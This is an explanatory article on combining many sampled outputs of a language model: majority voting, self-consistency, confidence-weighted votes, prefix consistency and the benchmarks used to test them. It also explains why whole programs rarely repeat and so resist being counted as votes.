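# Majority voting and other ways to combine many sampled outputs of a language model, and why code resists them

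## What is parallel sampling, and what has to be combined?

Parallel sampling means running a language model several times on the same question, each run independent of the others, and combining the results into one output. The combined output is meant to be right more often than a single run, but producing it takes several times as much computation. The way to combine the results depends on the kind of output the model returns.

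Suppose a model is asked five times how many positive integers below 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, and it answers 40, 31, 40, 40 and 50. The 31 comes from subtracting the multiples of 10 twice, and the 50 from removing the even numbers but forgetting the multiples of 5. Majority voting can combine these answers without knowing where the errors came from. It returns 40, which appears three times and is correct.

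Now suppose we ask the same model, again five times, to write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or `None` if there isn't one.

```python
# 1
def second(xs):
    s = sorted(set(xs))
    return s[-2] if len(s) > 1 else None

# 2
def second(xs):
    u = sorted(set(xs), reverse=True)
    if len(u) < 2:
        return None
    return u[1]

# 3
def second(nums):
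    rest = [n for n in nums if n != max(nums)]
    return max(rest) if rest else None

# 4
def second(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[-2] if len(xs) > 1 else None

# 5
def second(xs):
    top = best = None
    for x in xs:
        if top is None or x > top:
            top, best = x, top
        elif x != top and (best is None or x > best):
            best = x
    return best
```

Program 4 is wrong because it never removes duplicates, so on the list [3, 5, 5] it returns 5 instead of 3. The other four are correct, which is a larger majority than 40 had. But no two of the five texts are the same, so counting identical texts gives each program one vote. Programs 1 and 2 use the same idea and differ only in how the code is written.

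### Why repeated runs differ

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, give the probability of the next token $y$ as

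$$\Pr(y) = \frac{\exp(u_y/T)}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp(u_v/T)}$$

where $u_y$ is the logit of $y$, $V$ is the vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature, a number that the user or the developer sets. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This goes on until the model produces an end marker.

Temperature controls how much the draw favours the most probable token. Suppose there are three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At $T = 0.5$ they are 87%, 12% and 2%, and at $T = 2$ they are 51%, 31% and 19%. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the first token approaches 1, and the procedure becomes greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before drawing, for instance by keeping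 only the $k$ most probable.

Two runs differ because the draws differ, and one different token early on changes the context for everything after it. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) should in theory remove this variation, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 1,000 runs of a Qwen3 model at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long, on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". They differed because computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other requests the machine is handling at that moment. When the researchers fixed the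 order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Even with the deliberate randomness switched off, the most common of the 80 texts accounted for only 78 runs, under 8%. The first difference between the texts wasn't much of a disagreement, since Queens is in New York City.

Parallel sampling needs some randomness, since five copies of the same answer are no more useful than one. But Xiao and Zhu warn that a higher temperature increases variety while lowering the average quality of each run. *Semantic Voting* (2026) reports a case where the added variety did not make up for the lost quality. On a set of short Python tasks, a single greedy answer from one model was right 95.2% of the time, while the best methods for choosing among answers sampled at temperature 0.8 reached only 91.0% to 92.3%.

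A model can also be sampled sequentially, so that it sees its previous attempt, perhaps with some criticism, and tries again. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares parallel and sequential sampling on programming-contest problems, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Parallel sampling did consistently better, and for Gemini the advantage was largest on the hard questions.

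### The reasoning trace and the final answer

When a language model works through a problem before answering, it produces reasoning and an answer, and only the answers need to match in a vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) treats each output as a reasoning path $r_i$ and an answer $a_i$, which a simple parser extracts from the last sentence. In one example, the path is a few sentences about how many eggs a woman eats, bakes with and sells, and the answer is 18 (dollars). The paper introduced self-consistency, which samples many such pairs, discards the paths and takes a vote over the answers.

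Current reasoning models explicitly separate the reasoning from the answer. They write a reasoning trace, then a special marker that closes it, then the answer. The traces behind the three 40s above could have been completely different, one listing the last digits that qualify (1, 3, 7 and 9) and another adding and subtracting multiples. This wouldn't affect the result, because the vote counts only the answers. In the programming task, however, the answer is still a whole program even after the trace is removed.

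The methods that apply therefore depend on whether the task is closed-answer or open-ended. A closed-answer task has a short answer that can be checked for equality, such as a number or an option letter. An open-ended task, such as writing a program, a patch to existing code or a research report, can have many correct outputs that are worded differently. Wang, Wei and colleagues noted that self-consistency needs answers from a fixed set, but they thought it could extend to free text given a good measure of whether two texts agree.

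Open-ended tasks can still have objectively right and wrong outputs. Each of the five programs above is either right or wrong, and a few tests would show which. Comparing strings can fail even on closed tasks, since 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026), a selector based on symbolic equivalence of answers beat ordinary self-consistency by 4.67 percentage points on hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

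### How much there is to gain

Each complete output is a candidate, and N is the number of candidates for a question. Pass@1 is the chance that a single candidate is correct, and pass@N is the chance that at least one of the N is correct.

The gap between the two depends on where the model's errors fall. If a model with a Pass@1 of 50% has an even chance on every question, independently each time, its Pass@5 is $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97%. If it instead always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, its Pass@5 is still 50%, and the extra samples don't help. Real models fall between these extremes, at a point that varies a lot with the task. With the same Qwen3.6 model and five candidates per question, Hu measured a gap of 11.74 points on programming-contest problems and 3.03 points on graduate-level science questions. On the science questions, all five answers were the same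 in 87.54% of the sets.

A selector is any rule that picks one of the N candidates without seeing the correct answer. Majority voting is a selector, and so is a second model that reads all the candidates and names a favourite. Since a selector can only return something already in the set, Pass@N is a hard ceiling on its accuracy. A natural way to grade one is the share of the gap that it recovers:

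$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{\text{selector accuracy} - \text{Pass@1}}{\text{Pass@N} - \text{Pass@1}}$$

On the contest problems, Hu's first candidates were correct 72.33% of the time, and at least one of five was correct 84.07% of the time. A selector that ran each candidate on the example tests published with the problem reached 80.47%. It therefore achieved 8.14 of the possible 11.74 percentage points of improvement, or about 69%. In 339 of 2,888 cases, the first candidate failed and another would have passed, and the selector chose a correct one in 235 of them. It never replaced a correct program with a wrong one.

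A selector can also lower accuracy, which makes the share negative. When Hu had a language model choose among the candidates on the science questions, accuracy fell by 1.68 points. The share also doesn't show how many points a selector gains. Recovering 69% of an 11.74-point gap adds about 8 points, but recovering the same share of a 3.03-point gap would add about 2.

*Semantic Voting* divides the errors that remain after selection into generation failures, where no candidate is correct, and selection failures, where the selector passes over a correct candidate. In its experiments on short Python tasks, selection failures averaged 1.5% to 2.7% of problems, so even a perfect selector would have improved the results only slightly. Better selection can help more on harder tasks.

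### Three ways to combine

The simplest family of methods counts equal answers. Majority voting returns the answer that occurs most often, even if its share is under half (strictly speaking, a plurality). Counting requires a way to decide whether two answers are equal, but their text doesn't have to be identical. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) run all the candidate programs on the same M test inputs, discard any that crash, and return the program whose outputs agree most with those of the others. This works without knowing the correct outputs. On the list [3, 5, 5], the five programs above return 3, 3, 3, 5 and 3, so there is a majority again.

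Other methods ignore agreement and pick a candidate by a separate signal of quality. Xiao and Zhu describe the general recipe, best-of-N, in which a verifier scores each candidate and the highest-scoring one is chosen. The verifier can be a set of tests, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs), a language model acting as judge, or the generating model's own confidence. *ModeX* (2026) includes several of these as baselines, among them a judge choosing from 4 or 16 candidates, a reward model choosing from 16, and a rule that keeps the output with the lowest average uncertainty. All of these methods depend on the signal being accurate. Xiao and Zhu point out that a weak verifier can give a high score to flawed reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

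The remaining option is to build a new output from many samples instead of choosing one of them. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) has a model write K separate reasoning traces, then averages the logits from all K at every step of the answer to produce a single text. Another method gives a model several finished candidates and has it write a new answer from them. Either way, the result may match none of the candidates the model would have written separately. It can be right when all of those candidates are wrong, so pass@N is no longer an upper bound on accuracy. It can also be wrong when most of them are right.

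### The benchmarks

Researchers in this area test their methods on a fairly small stock of benchmarks. Three have closed answers:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Papers usually name the year, as in AIME 2025.
- GPQA tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry with multiple-choice questions. Its most demanding subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198 of them and is the source of the science results above.
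- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems whose answers are numbers or short expressions. ModeX files it under open-ended tasks, since it selects among whole written solutions, but the final answers can be compared directly.

The other four ask for code:

- HumanEval+ asks for 164 short Python functions and checks them with many more tests than the original HumanEval did. Hu treats it as saturated.
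- MBPP+ does the same for short, mostly beginner-level Python tasks.
- LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests, in dated releases such as v5 and v6. Hu's version has 1,055 problems, and a program must pass the hidden tests as well as the published ones.
- SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. The model gets the text of a GitHub issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch that passes tests it never sees.

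SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that software engineers picked out of 1,699 as fair, but its creators abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. In 59.4% of them, flaws in the tests or the problem description made the task extremely difficult or impossible. For example, some tests required a particular function name that the issue never mentioned. Every leading model the company checked could also reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks, which means that the material had been in its training data.

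Both faults distort measurements of how well a method combines patches. If the tests reject a correct patch, the measured Pass@N is too low, and a selector that chose that patch gets no credit. If the model has memorized the fix, Pass@1 is too high, and any method can improve on it less than it could on unfamiliar code.

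## Why does voting improve short answers, and when does it make them worse?

Self-consistency, the method of Wang and colleagues, takes a majority vote over the final answers of N reasoning traces. If these answers are $a_1, \ldots, a_N$, it returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if candidate $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 if it didn't. The sum is the number of votes for $a$. Nothing in the formula checks whether an answer is right, so it isn't obvious why the most popular answer should beat a single attempt.

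### What the vote estimates

For any given question, a model has some probability of ending at each possible answer. Many different traces can lead to the same answer, and the total probability of the answer is the sum over all of them:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $r$ runs over every possible reasoning trace. This total is the answer marginal. There are far too many possible traces to compute it directly, but sampling gives an estimate. If the marginal of the answer 40 is 60%, about 60% of the candidates will end in 40. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the vote as a Monte Carlo estimate (one made from random draws) of the model's distribution over answers. With enough samples, the vote returns the answer with the highest marginal.

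Greedy decoding doesn't do this, because the most probable way to start a solution may not lead to the most probable answer. In the earlier question about the integers below 100, suppose a model subtracts multiples 40% of the time, and always makes a mistake and gets 31. It lists the possible last digits 30% of the time, and the remaining 30% of the time it takes the 50 odd numbers and removes the ten that end in 5. Both routes give 40, the correct answer. Greedy decoding follows the most probable opening and returns 31 every time. Voting combines the other two routes, so 40 wins with about 60% of the votes.

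This explains why the vote finds the model's most probable answer, but not why that answer should be correct. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same final answer more often than incorrect ones do. A problem usually has one right answer and many possible mistakes, and different mistakes tend to produce different numbers.

Early experiments compared a majority vote over 40 samples per question with a single greedy answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.1% to 78.0%. The gains were smaller on a set of difficult school science questions, where PaLM rose from 85.2% to 88.7%. The weakest model, UL2-20B, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, and it scored 0% with or without voting on a task of joining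 the last letters of four words.

These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) left GSM8K out of its experiments because it was too easy for the models tested, which had at most 32 billion parameters.

### When a minority answer wins, and when it loses

Since a plurality is enough, a correct answer only needs more votes than any single wrong answer gets.

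Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.40, and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.10. The model is wrong 60% of the time. Now take three votes and break ties at random. The correct answer can win in two ways:

- It gets at least two of the three votes. The probability of this is $3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352$.
- It gets one vote, the other two go to different wrong answers, and it wins the three-way tie. The probability of this is $0.432 \times \frac{5}{6} \times \frac{1}{3} = 0.12$.

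Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. If we take three independent samples and choose the most common answer, breaking ties at random, we get the right answer 47.2% of the time. With five samples this rises to 59.6%, and it approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, even though each sample is still wrong 60% of the time.

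Now suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.35 and the same wrong answer the other 65% of the time. Three votes return the correct answer with probability $3 \times 0.35^2 \times 0.65 + 0.35^3$, or 28.2%, which is lower than the 35% from a single sample. With 64 votes the probability falls below 1%.

The correct answer is only slightly less likely here than in the previous case (0.35 against 0.40), but the outcome is the opposite because the wrong samples all give the same answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* proves that as the number of votes grows, the chance that the correct answer outvotes a given wrong one goes to 1 if the correct answer is more probable, goes to 0 if it is less probable, and stays at one half if the two are equally probable. When there are only two possible answers, the more probable one has a probability above one half, so voting converges on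 the correct answer only if Pass@1 is above 50%, as Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*.

How many votes this takes depends on the size of the lead. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a guarantee: if the most probable answer leads the runner-up by $\gamma$ and there are $|A|$ possible answers, then N votes return it with probability at least

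$$1 - (|A| - 1)\, e^{-N\gamma^2/2}$$

In the first example $\gamma$ is 0.30 and there are seven answers, so 143 votes are enough to guarantee 99%. This bound is very cautious, since with five votes it gives no guarantee, though the true figure is 59.6%. Because $\gamma$ appears squared, an answer with half the lead needs about four times as many votes. The bound applies equally when the leading answer is wrong.

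Temperature affects which answer gets the most votes and by how much it leads. Li and colleagues found that raising the temperature made single samples less accurate but improved the accuracy that voting reached with many samples, which often peaked near a temperature of 1. With few samples, lower temperatures did better because the leading answer stood out after fewer votes. They built a method that adjusts the temperature based on the lead observed so far, but the gains were small. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with 40 samples, it raised the average accuracy over ten starting temperatures from 51.8% to 53.2%.

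### Voting without limit

Komiyama and colleagues asked how accurate voting would be with infinitely many samples, a limit they call best-of-∞. They estimated it by collecting at least 80 answers to every problem from each of 11 open-weight models. Some of the results, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2025, one sample | AIME 2025, limit | GPQA Diamond, one sample | GPQA Diamond, limit | MATH-500, one sample | MATH-500, limit |
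|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4 | 90.0 | 64.2 | 72.2 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7 | 80.0 | 67.0 | 70.7 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3 | 83.3 | 65.8 | 72.7 | 87.8 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8 | 90.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 |

The limit was higher than the single-sample score for every model and benchmark tested, but the single-sample score predicts the limit poorly. GPT-OSS-20B and MetaStone are almost equally accurate on AIME 2025 when sampled once, yet voting adds about 16 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 5 for MetaStone.

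Voting picks the correct answer when that answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most attempts are wrong. On problem 13 of AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B gave the correct answer, 204, in only 17 of 85 attempts, but no wrong answer came up as often, so 204 wins the vote. On problem 30 it was right at nearly the same rate, in 14 of 85 attempts, but the vote goes to a wrong answer, 188. On problem 15 it was never right. Phi-4-reasoning was also never right on that problem in 160 attempts, and both models' most common answer was 147.

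Many questions don't need 100 votes. If the first few samples agree, the winner is probably already clear, so Komiyama and colleagues check after each sample whether they can stop. They start from a prior that leaves some probability for answers the model hasn't given yet, and update it with the votes. They then draw 1,000 sets of answer probabilities from the updated distribution and count how often the current leader is the most probable answer. From this count they compute a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the votes favour the hypothesis that the leader is the model's most probable answer over the hypothesis that it isn't. Sampling ends when the factor passes a chosen threshold or the total reaches 100.

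For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, this rule needed an average of 3 samples to match a fixed 10, and about 10 to match a fixed 100. It saved proportionally fewer tokens, because it tends to stop early on easy questions with short traces.

*CITE* (2026) takes a different statistical approach, bounding the probability of misidentifying the model's most likely answer, whenever sampling stops. However, both rules test whether an answer is the model's most likely one, so on a question like problem 15 they would select 147 with high confidence.

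Voting can also combine several models, with each vote sampled from a model picked at random according to fixed weights. With a single sample, it is best to always use the strongest model, but with many votes a weaker model can help if its errors fall on different questions. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B approaches 90.0% accuracy as the number of votes grows and Phi-4-reasoning approaches 83.3%, but a mixture of 70% GPT-OSS-20B and 30% Phi-4-reasoning approaches 93.3%. Phi-4-reasoning contributes problem 30, which it gets right in 48 of 160 attempts, enough to make the correct answer its most common one.

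Komiyama and colleagues' method for finding good weights requires questions with known answers. For each question, there is a region of possible weightings in which the correct answer wins. The best weighting lies where the most regions overlap, and standard optimization software can find it.

The gain from 90.0% to 93.3% is one problem out of 30. In a more demanding test, the researchers fitted weights on AIME 2024 and applied them to new questions from AIME 2025. The mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 three-model combinations and did worse in the other 59.

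### When most questions get worse

Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on many individual questions, but on AIME 2025 it hurts few of them. The per-problem counts in *Best-of-∞* imply that unlimited voting lowers the chance of a correct answer on 2 of the 30 problems for GPT-OSS-20B (problems 14 and 30) and on 4 for Phi-4-reasoning.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested majority voting on GPQA Diamond with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Bahuguna drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-vote majority with that of one sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

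These results are compatible because the losses are usually smaller than the gains. Suppose a model is right 15% of the time on three questions, where one wrong answer is more common than the right one, and 60% of the time on two others. A single sample scores 33% on average. A vote over many samples scores 0% on the first three and 100% on the other two, so it averages 40% even though voting lowers the score on three of the five questions.

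The 56.6% figure counts a question that drops from 2% to 0 the same as one that drops by 47 points, the largest loss for Qwen. Someone who has to choose one policy for all the questions should still prefer voting to a single sample, if a gain of 3 or 4 points justifies taking 64 times as many samples. The study does show that it would be very useful to know in advance which questions to vote on. Using the correct answers to choose the best number of votes for each question would give 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Bahuguna estimates that these figures are a few points too high, because the same samples are used both to choose the number and to measure the result, but that still leaves a gain of roughly 10 to 14 points over a single sample.

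Bahuguna tested two rules that try to make this choice without knowing the answers:

- **Agreement.** Draw 8 samples. If at least 75% agree, return their answer, and otherwise take the full 64-sample vote. This scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, about 0.1 points below always using 64. It did save about a third of the samples.
- **Entropy.** Draw 4 samples and measure how uncertain the model was about each token, on average. If the uncertainty is low, return their majority answer, and otherwise use 64. This didn't improve accuracy either. The average covers about 600 tokens of reasoning, only one of which is the answer, so it mostly measures how predictable the prose is.

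The agreement rule fails because agreement is a poor predictor of correctness here. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its leading answer had less than half of the votes. Bahuguna has no explanation for this. Both rules are also limited because they only choose between a small vote and a large one from the same model. If a wrong answer leads, the small vote is better only because it is noisier, and so more likely to pick a different answer by chance.

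Bahuguna fixed the predictions before analysing 151 of the 198 questions, and all the predictions held, so the basic result is probably not a fluke for these models. It is unclear how far the result generalizes, because both models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and were not trained to reason at length, and Llama's single-sample accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna tried to repeat the study with three reasoning models on hosted services, but one was unavailable and the others often ran out of tokens before answering. Komiyama and colleagues report averages for six reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, and all six improved, by 1.2 to 8.0 points, but they don't say how many individual questions got worse.

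The format of the questions probably matters too. AIME has a thousand possible answers, so wrong votes can spread across many of them and a correct answer can win with 20% of the votes. GPQA has only four options, so the winning answer needs at least 25%, and the wrong options are written to be plausible.

With very small models, five votes may also fail to produce a clear leader. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, tested models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH-500, with five votes per question. Depending on the model and benchmark, voting corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4% to 12.5% of the questions and replaced a correct one with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5%. Voting raised accuracy in seven of eight settings and lowered it by 3 points in the other, which used a compressed version of the smaller model. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting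 did harm, the winner had at most two of the five votes, which is weak evidence about which answer the model favours. More samples would identify the favoured answer, but the researchers took only five, so their data can't show whether it was the correct one.

### Errors that all samples share

The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group decisions, makes voting look more powerful than it is. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states the theorem for committees of models. If the voters are independent and each is right more than half of the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the committee grows. Eleven independent voters who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 92% of the time.

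It is tempting to apply this to a model with a Pass@1 of 70%. But 70% is an average over questions. The model may be right 95% of the time on some questions and 10% on others, and on the latter it is a bad juror no matter how many times it votes. The samples for one question really are independent draws. They all come from the same distribution, though, and if the model has a misconception about the question, every draw can reflect it. As N grows, accuracy therefore approaches a fixed number:

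$$\text{limit accuracy} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\, P(a_q^* \mid q) > \max_{a \neq a_q^*} P(a \mid q) \,\right]$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions and $a_q^*$ is the correct answer to question $q$. This is the share of questions on which the correct answer is the model's favourite. More samples bring the vote closer to this number, but can't raise it.

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) measured how much of majority voting's error a better selector could fix. They sampled 16 answers per problem from each of three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems. The majority was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. When the majority was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 samples in 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no selector could have helped.

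They then tried to correct the vote with eight further responses, replacing its answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. When the responses came from the same model, this almost never happened, and with a threshold of seven or eight it never did. When the model instead wrote programs to compute the answer, and at least six of the eight programs agreed on a new one, the method fixed 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Running a program can avoid a mistake that the model repeats whenever it works in prose. Adding a stronger model also fixed errors, but the combination never clearly beat the stronger model alone.

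Adding more models doesn't guarantee independent errors, either, because the models learn from overlapping data. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that figure overstates how much knowledge the vote left unused, because on a multiple-choice test some of the 15 will be right by luck.

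In a comparison of selectors by Komiyama and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B answered each AIME 2025 problem five times. Picking one answer at random was right 76.3% of the time, majority voting 85.4%, and a perfect selector, which always found a correct answer if there was one (Pass@N), 91.0%. Voting recovered 62% of the gap between random choice and the perfect selector. A language model acting as judge scored 82.9%, and three reward models scored about 80%. On GPQA Diamond, random choice scored 67.7%, voting 70.1% and the perfect selector 86.0%, so voting recovered only 13% of the gap. But someone who guessed at random five times among four options would hit the right one at least once 76% of the time, so much of the gap on GPQA may consist of lucky guesses that no selector could recognize.

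### Should confident answers count for more?

If a correct answer is in the sample but in the minority, it could still win if its votes counted for more. In confidence-weighted voting, each candidate gets a score $c_i$ and the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \, \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

In 2022, Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability the model assigned to that output, adjusted for length. PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K with weighted voting and 74.4% with plain voting. The weights made little difference because they were nearly equal.

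Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, had more success with a method called P(True). After each answer, they prompted the model to say whether it was correct, as a 1 or a 0, and used the probability of the 1 as the score. This adds only about 20 tokens per candidate. They then widened the differences between scores with a softmax and weighted the votes by the results. Across nine models and four benchmarks, 10 weighted votes were as accurate on average as 18.6 plain ones.

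That is a substantial saving in samples, but accuracy improved only slightly for the same number of samples. With 10 votes, P(True) raised accuracy by a relative 1.1%, which would take 60% to about 60.7%, for example.

They also compared P(True) with other sources of confidence, and the results were surprising:

| Source of confidence | Calibration error (lower is better) | Correct answer gets the higher score | Samples saved with 10 votes |
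|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the output | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The best-calibrated source was the least useful for voting. Suppose a model is right on 95% of its attempts at easy questions and 5% of its attempts at hard ones, and it scores every easy attempt 0.95 and every hard attempt 0.05. These scores are perfectly calibrated but useless in a vote, because all the candidates for a given question have the same weight. The third column measures what matters for voting, which is how often a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect answer to the same question. Chance would give 50%, so even P(True) is not a very strong signal.

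Bahuguna found the same distinction on GPQA, using a score based only on the answer token: how much more probable the model rated its chosen option than the next best one. Across all questions, high scores were somewhat more common among correct answers. Among samples for the same question, there was no detectable difference between correct and incorrect answers. Even when most of its other samples disagreed, Qwen typically favored its chosen option at odds of over 700 million to one. The reasoning has already determined the letter by the time the model writes it.

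Confidence scores also tend to be weakest on hard questions, where voting most needs improvement. Iwase and colleagues tested several scores on five reasoning models and found that they often separated correct from incorrect traces no better than chance. For one of the models, Ministral3-14B, a score based on token probabilities was worse than chance on all four benchmarks, so it tended to favour the wrong traces. A vote weighted by such scores is about as accurate as a plain vote, or less accurate.

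An alternative, prefix consistency, tests each answer without asking the model how confident it is. It cuts each trace off after three quarters of its length, has the model write the rest again, and checks whether the same answer comes back. Correct answers came back more often than wrong ones for every model and benchmark. For GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad-level science questions, correct answers came back 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. An answer that comes back gets a full vote, and if the two answers differ, each gets a smaller one.

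This can overturn a majority. Go back to the example with a correct answer at 0.35 and a single wrong one at 0.65, and suppose that they reappear at these two rates. When the original and the regenerated answer differ, both options get the same small vote, and this cancels out. What remains is the full votes: $0.35 \times 0.660 = 0.231$ for the correct answer and $0.65 \times 0.223 = 0.145$ for the wrong one. The correct answer now wins as N grows, where plain voting would almost certainly have lost it. In general, with two possible answers, the correct one wins if its probability is above

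$$\frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

where $r_C$ and $r_W$ are the rates at which correct and wrong answers reappear. In this case the threshold is about 25%, down from 50%. A real question can have different rates from the average, so the threshold won't hold for each one.

Prefix consistency separated correct from incorrect traces better than any other score in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark tested. It reached 99% of the improvement available from plain voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, including those used for regeneration. It helped least where accuracy had little room to improve. On AIME 2025, Nemotron3-30B is right 90.2% of the time with one sample and 96.7% with unlimited voting, and the method needed more tokens than plain voting.

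However, weighting votes by accurate scores can't always overcome a common wrong answer's lead in votes. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that if the best answer is rare enough among the samples, weighted voting can keep falling short of it by a fixed amount, no matter how many samples are drawn.

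## Why can complete programs not be counted as votes?

For majority voting to work, a task has to meet three conditions:

- There is a test of whether two outputs are the same answer.
- The test is cheap enough to apply to all the candidates.
- There are few enough distinct answers that some of them come up more than once.

A multiple-choice question meets all three with no clean-up. A mathematics question with a short answer meets them after some clean-up, since the same number can be written in many ways. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper on a training method, describes a clean-up procedure for MATH, whose answers include fractions, roots, intervals and polynomials. The software takes the last boxed expression, or the expression after "the final answer is" if there is no box. It doesn't fall back on the last number in the output, because a number from the reasoning can match the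 correct answer by luck. It then puts fractions and roots into a standard form and removes units, currency symbols and digit separators. If two answers still look different, it compares them as numbers with a tolerance of one millionth. If that fails, it subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero. These steps treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal.

The subtraction can be slow, so the software stops it after five seconds. Comparing every pair of 64 candidates would take 2,016 subtractions, but the clean-up usually leaves only a handful of different strings. Five strings form 10 pairs, which take at most 50 seconds to compare, so the method is practical for a vote.

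Clean-up still fails to match some equivalent answers. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that a rule-based checker can mark as wrong, such as an interval that ends in ∞ where the reference answer has +∞. A missed match splits the votes for one answer. If four of twelve candidates write the correct answer as 1/2, three write it as 0.5, and the other five agree on a wrong answer, the wrong answer wins unless the software merges the first two groups.

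Majority voting doesn't suit all of mathematics either, because two correct proofs of the same theorem can differ as much as two correct programs. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark drawn from a university mathematics competition, keeps only the problems with a unique numeric or algebraic answer.

### How often a text repeats

If two candidates have been identical so far, the chance that they also share the next token is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible tokens. If the model gives one token 97.4% and another 2.6%, this is $0.974^2 + 0.026^2$, or about 0.95. So two candidates have a 95% chance of matching only when the model is very sure of the next token.

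If the chance is 0.95 at every token, two texts of $\ell$ tokens are identical with probability $0.95^{\ell}$:

| Length in tokens | Chance that two samples are identical | Expected matching pairs among 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 1,728 |
| 10 | 60% | 1,207 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 155 |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 0.07 |

A number fits in three tokens, while a program of perhaps twenty lines takes 200. Among 64 such programs, there is about a 93% chance that no two are the same. It would take about 240 to expect one matching pair.

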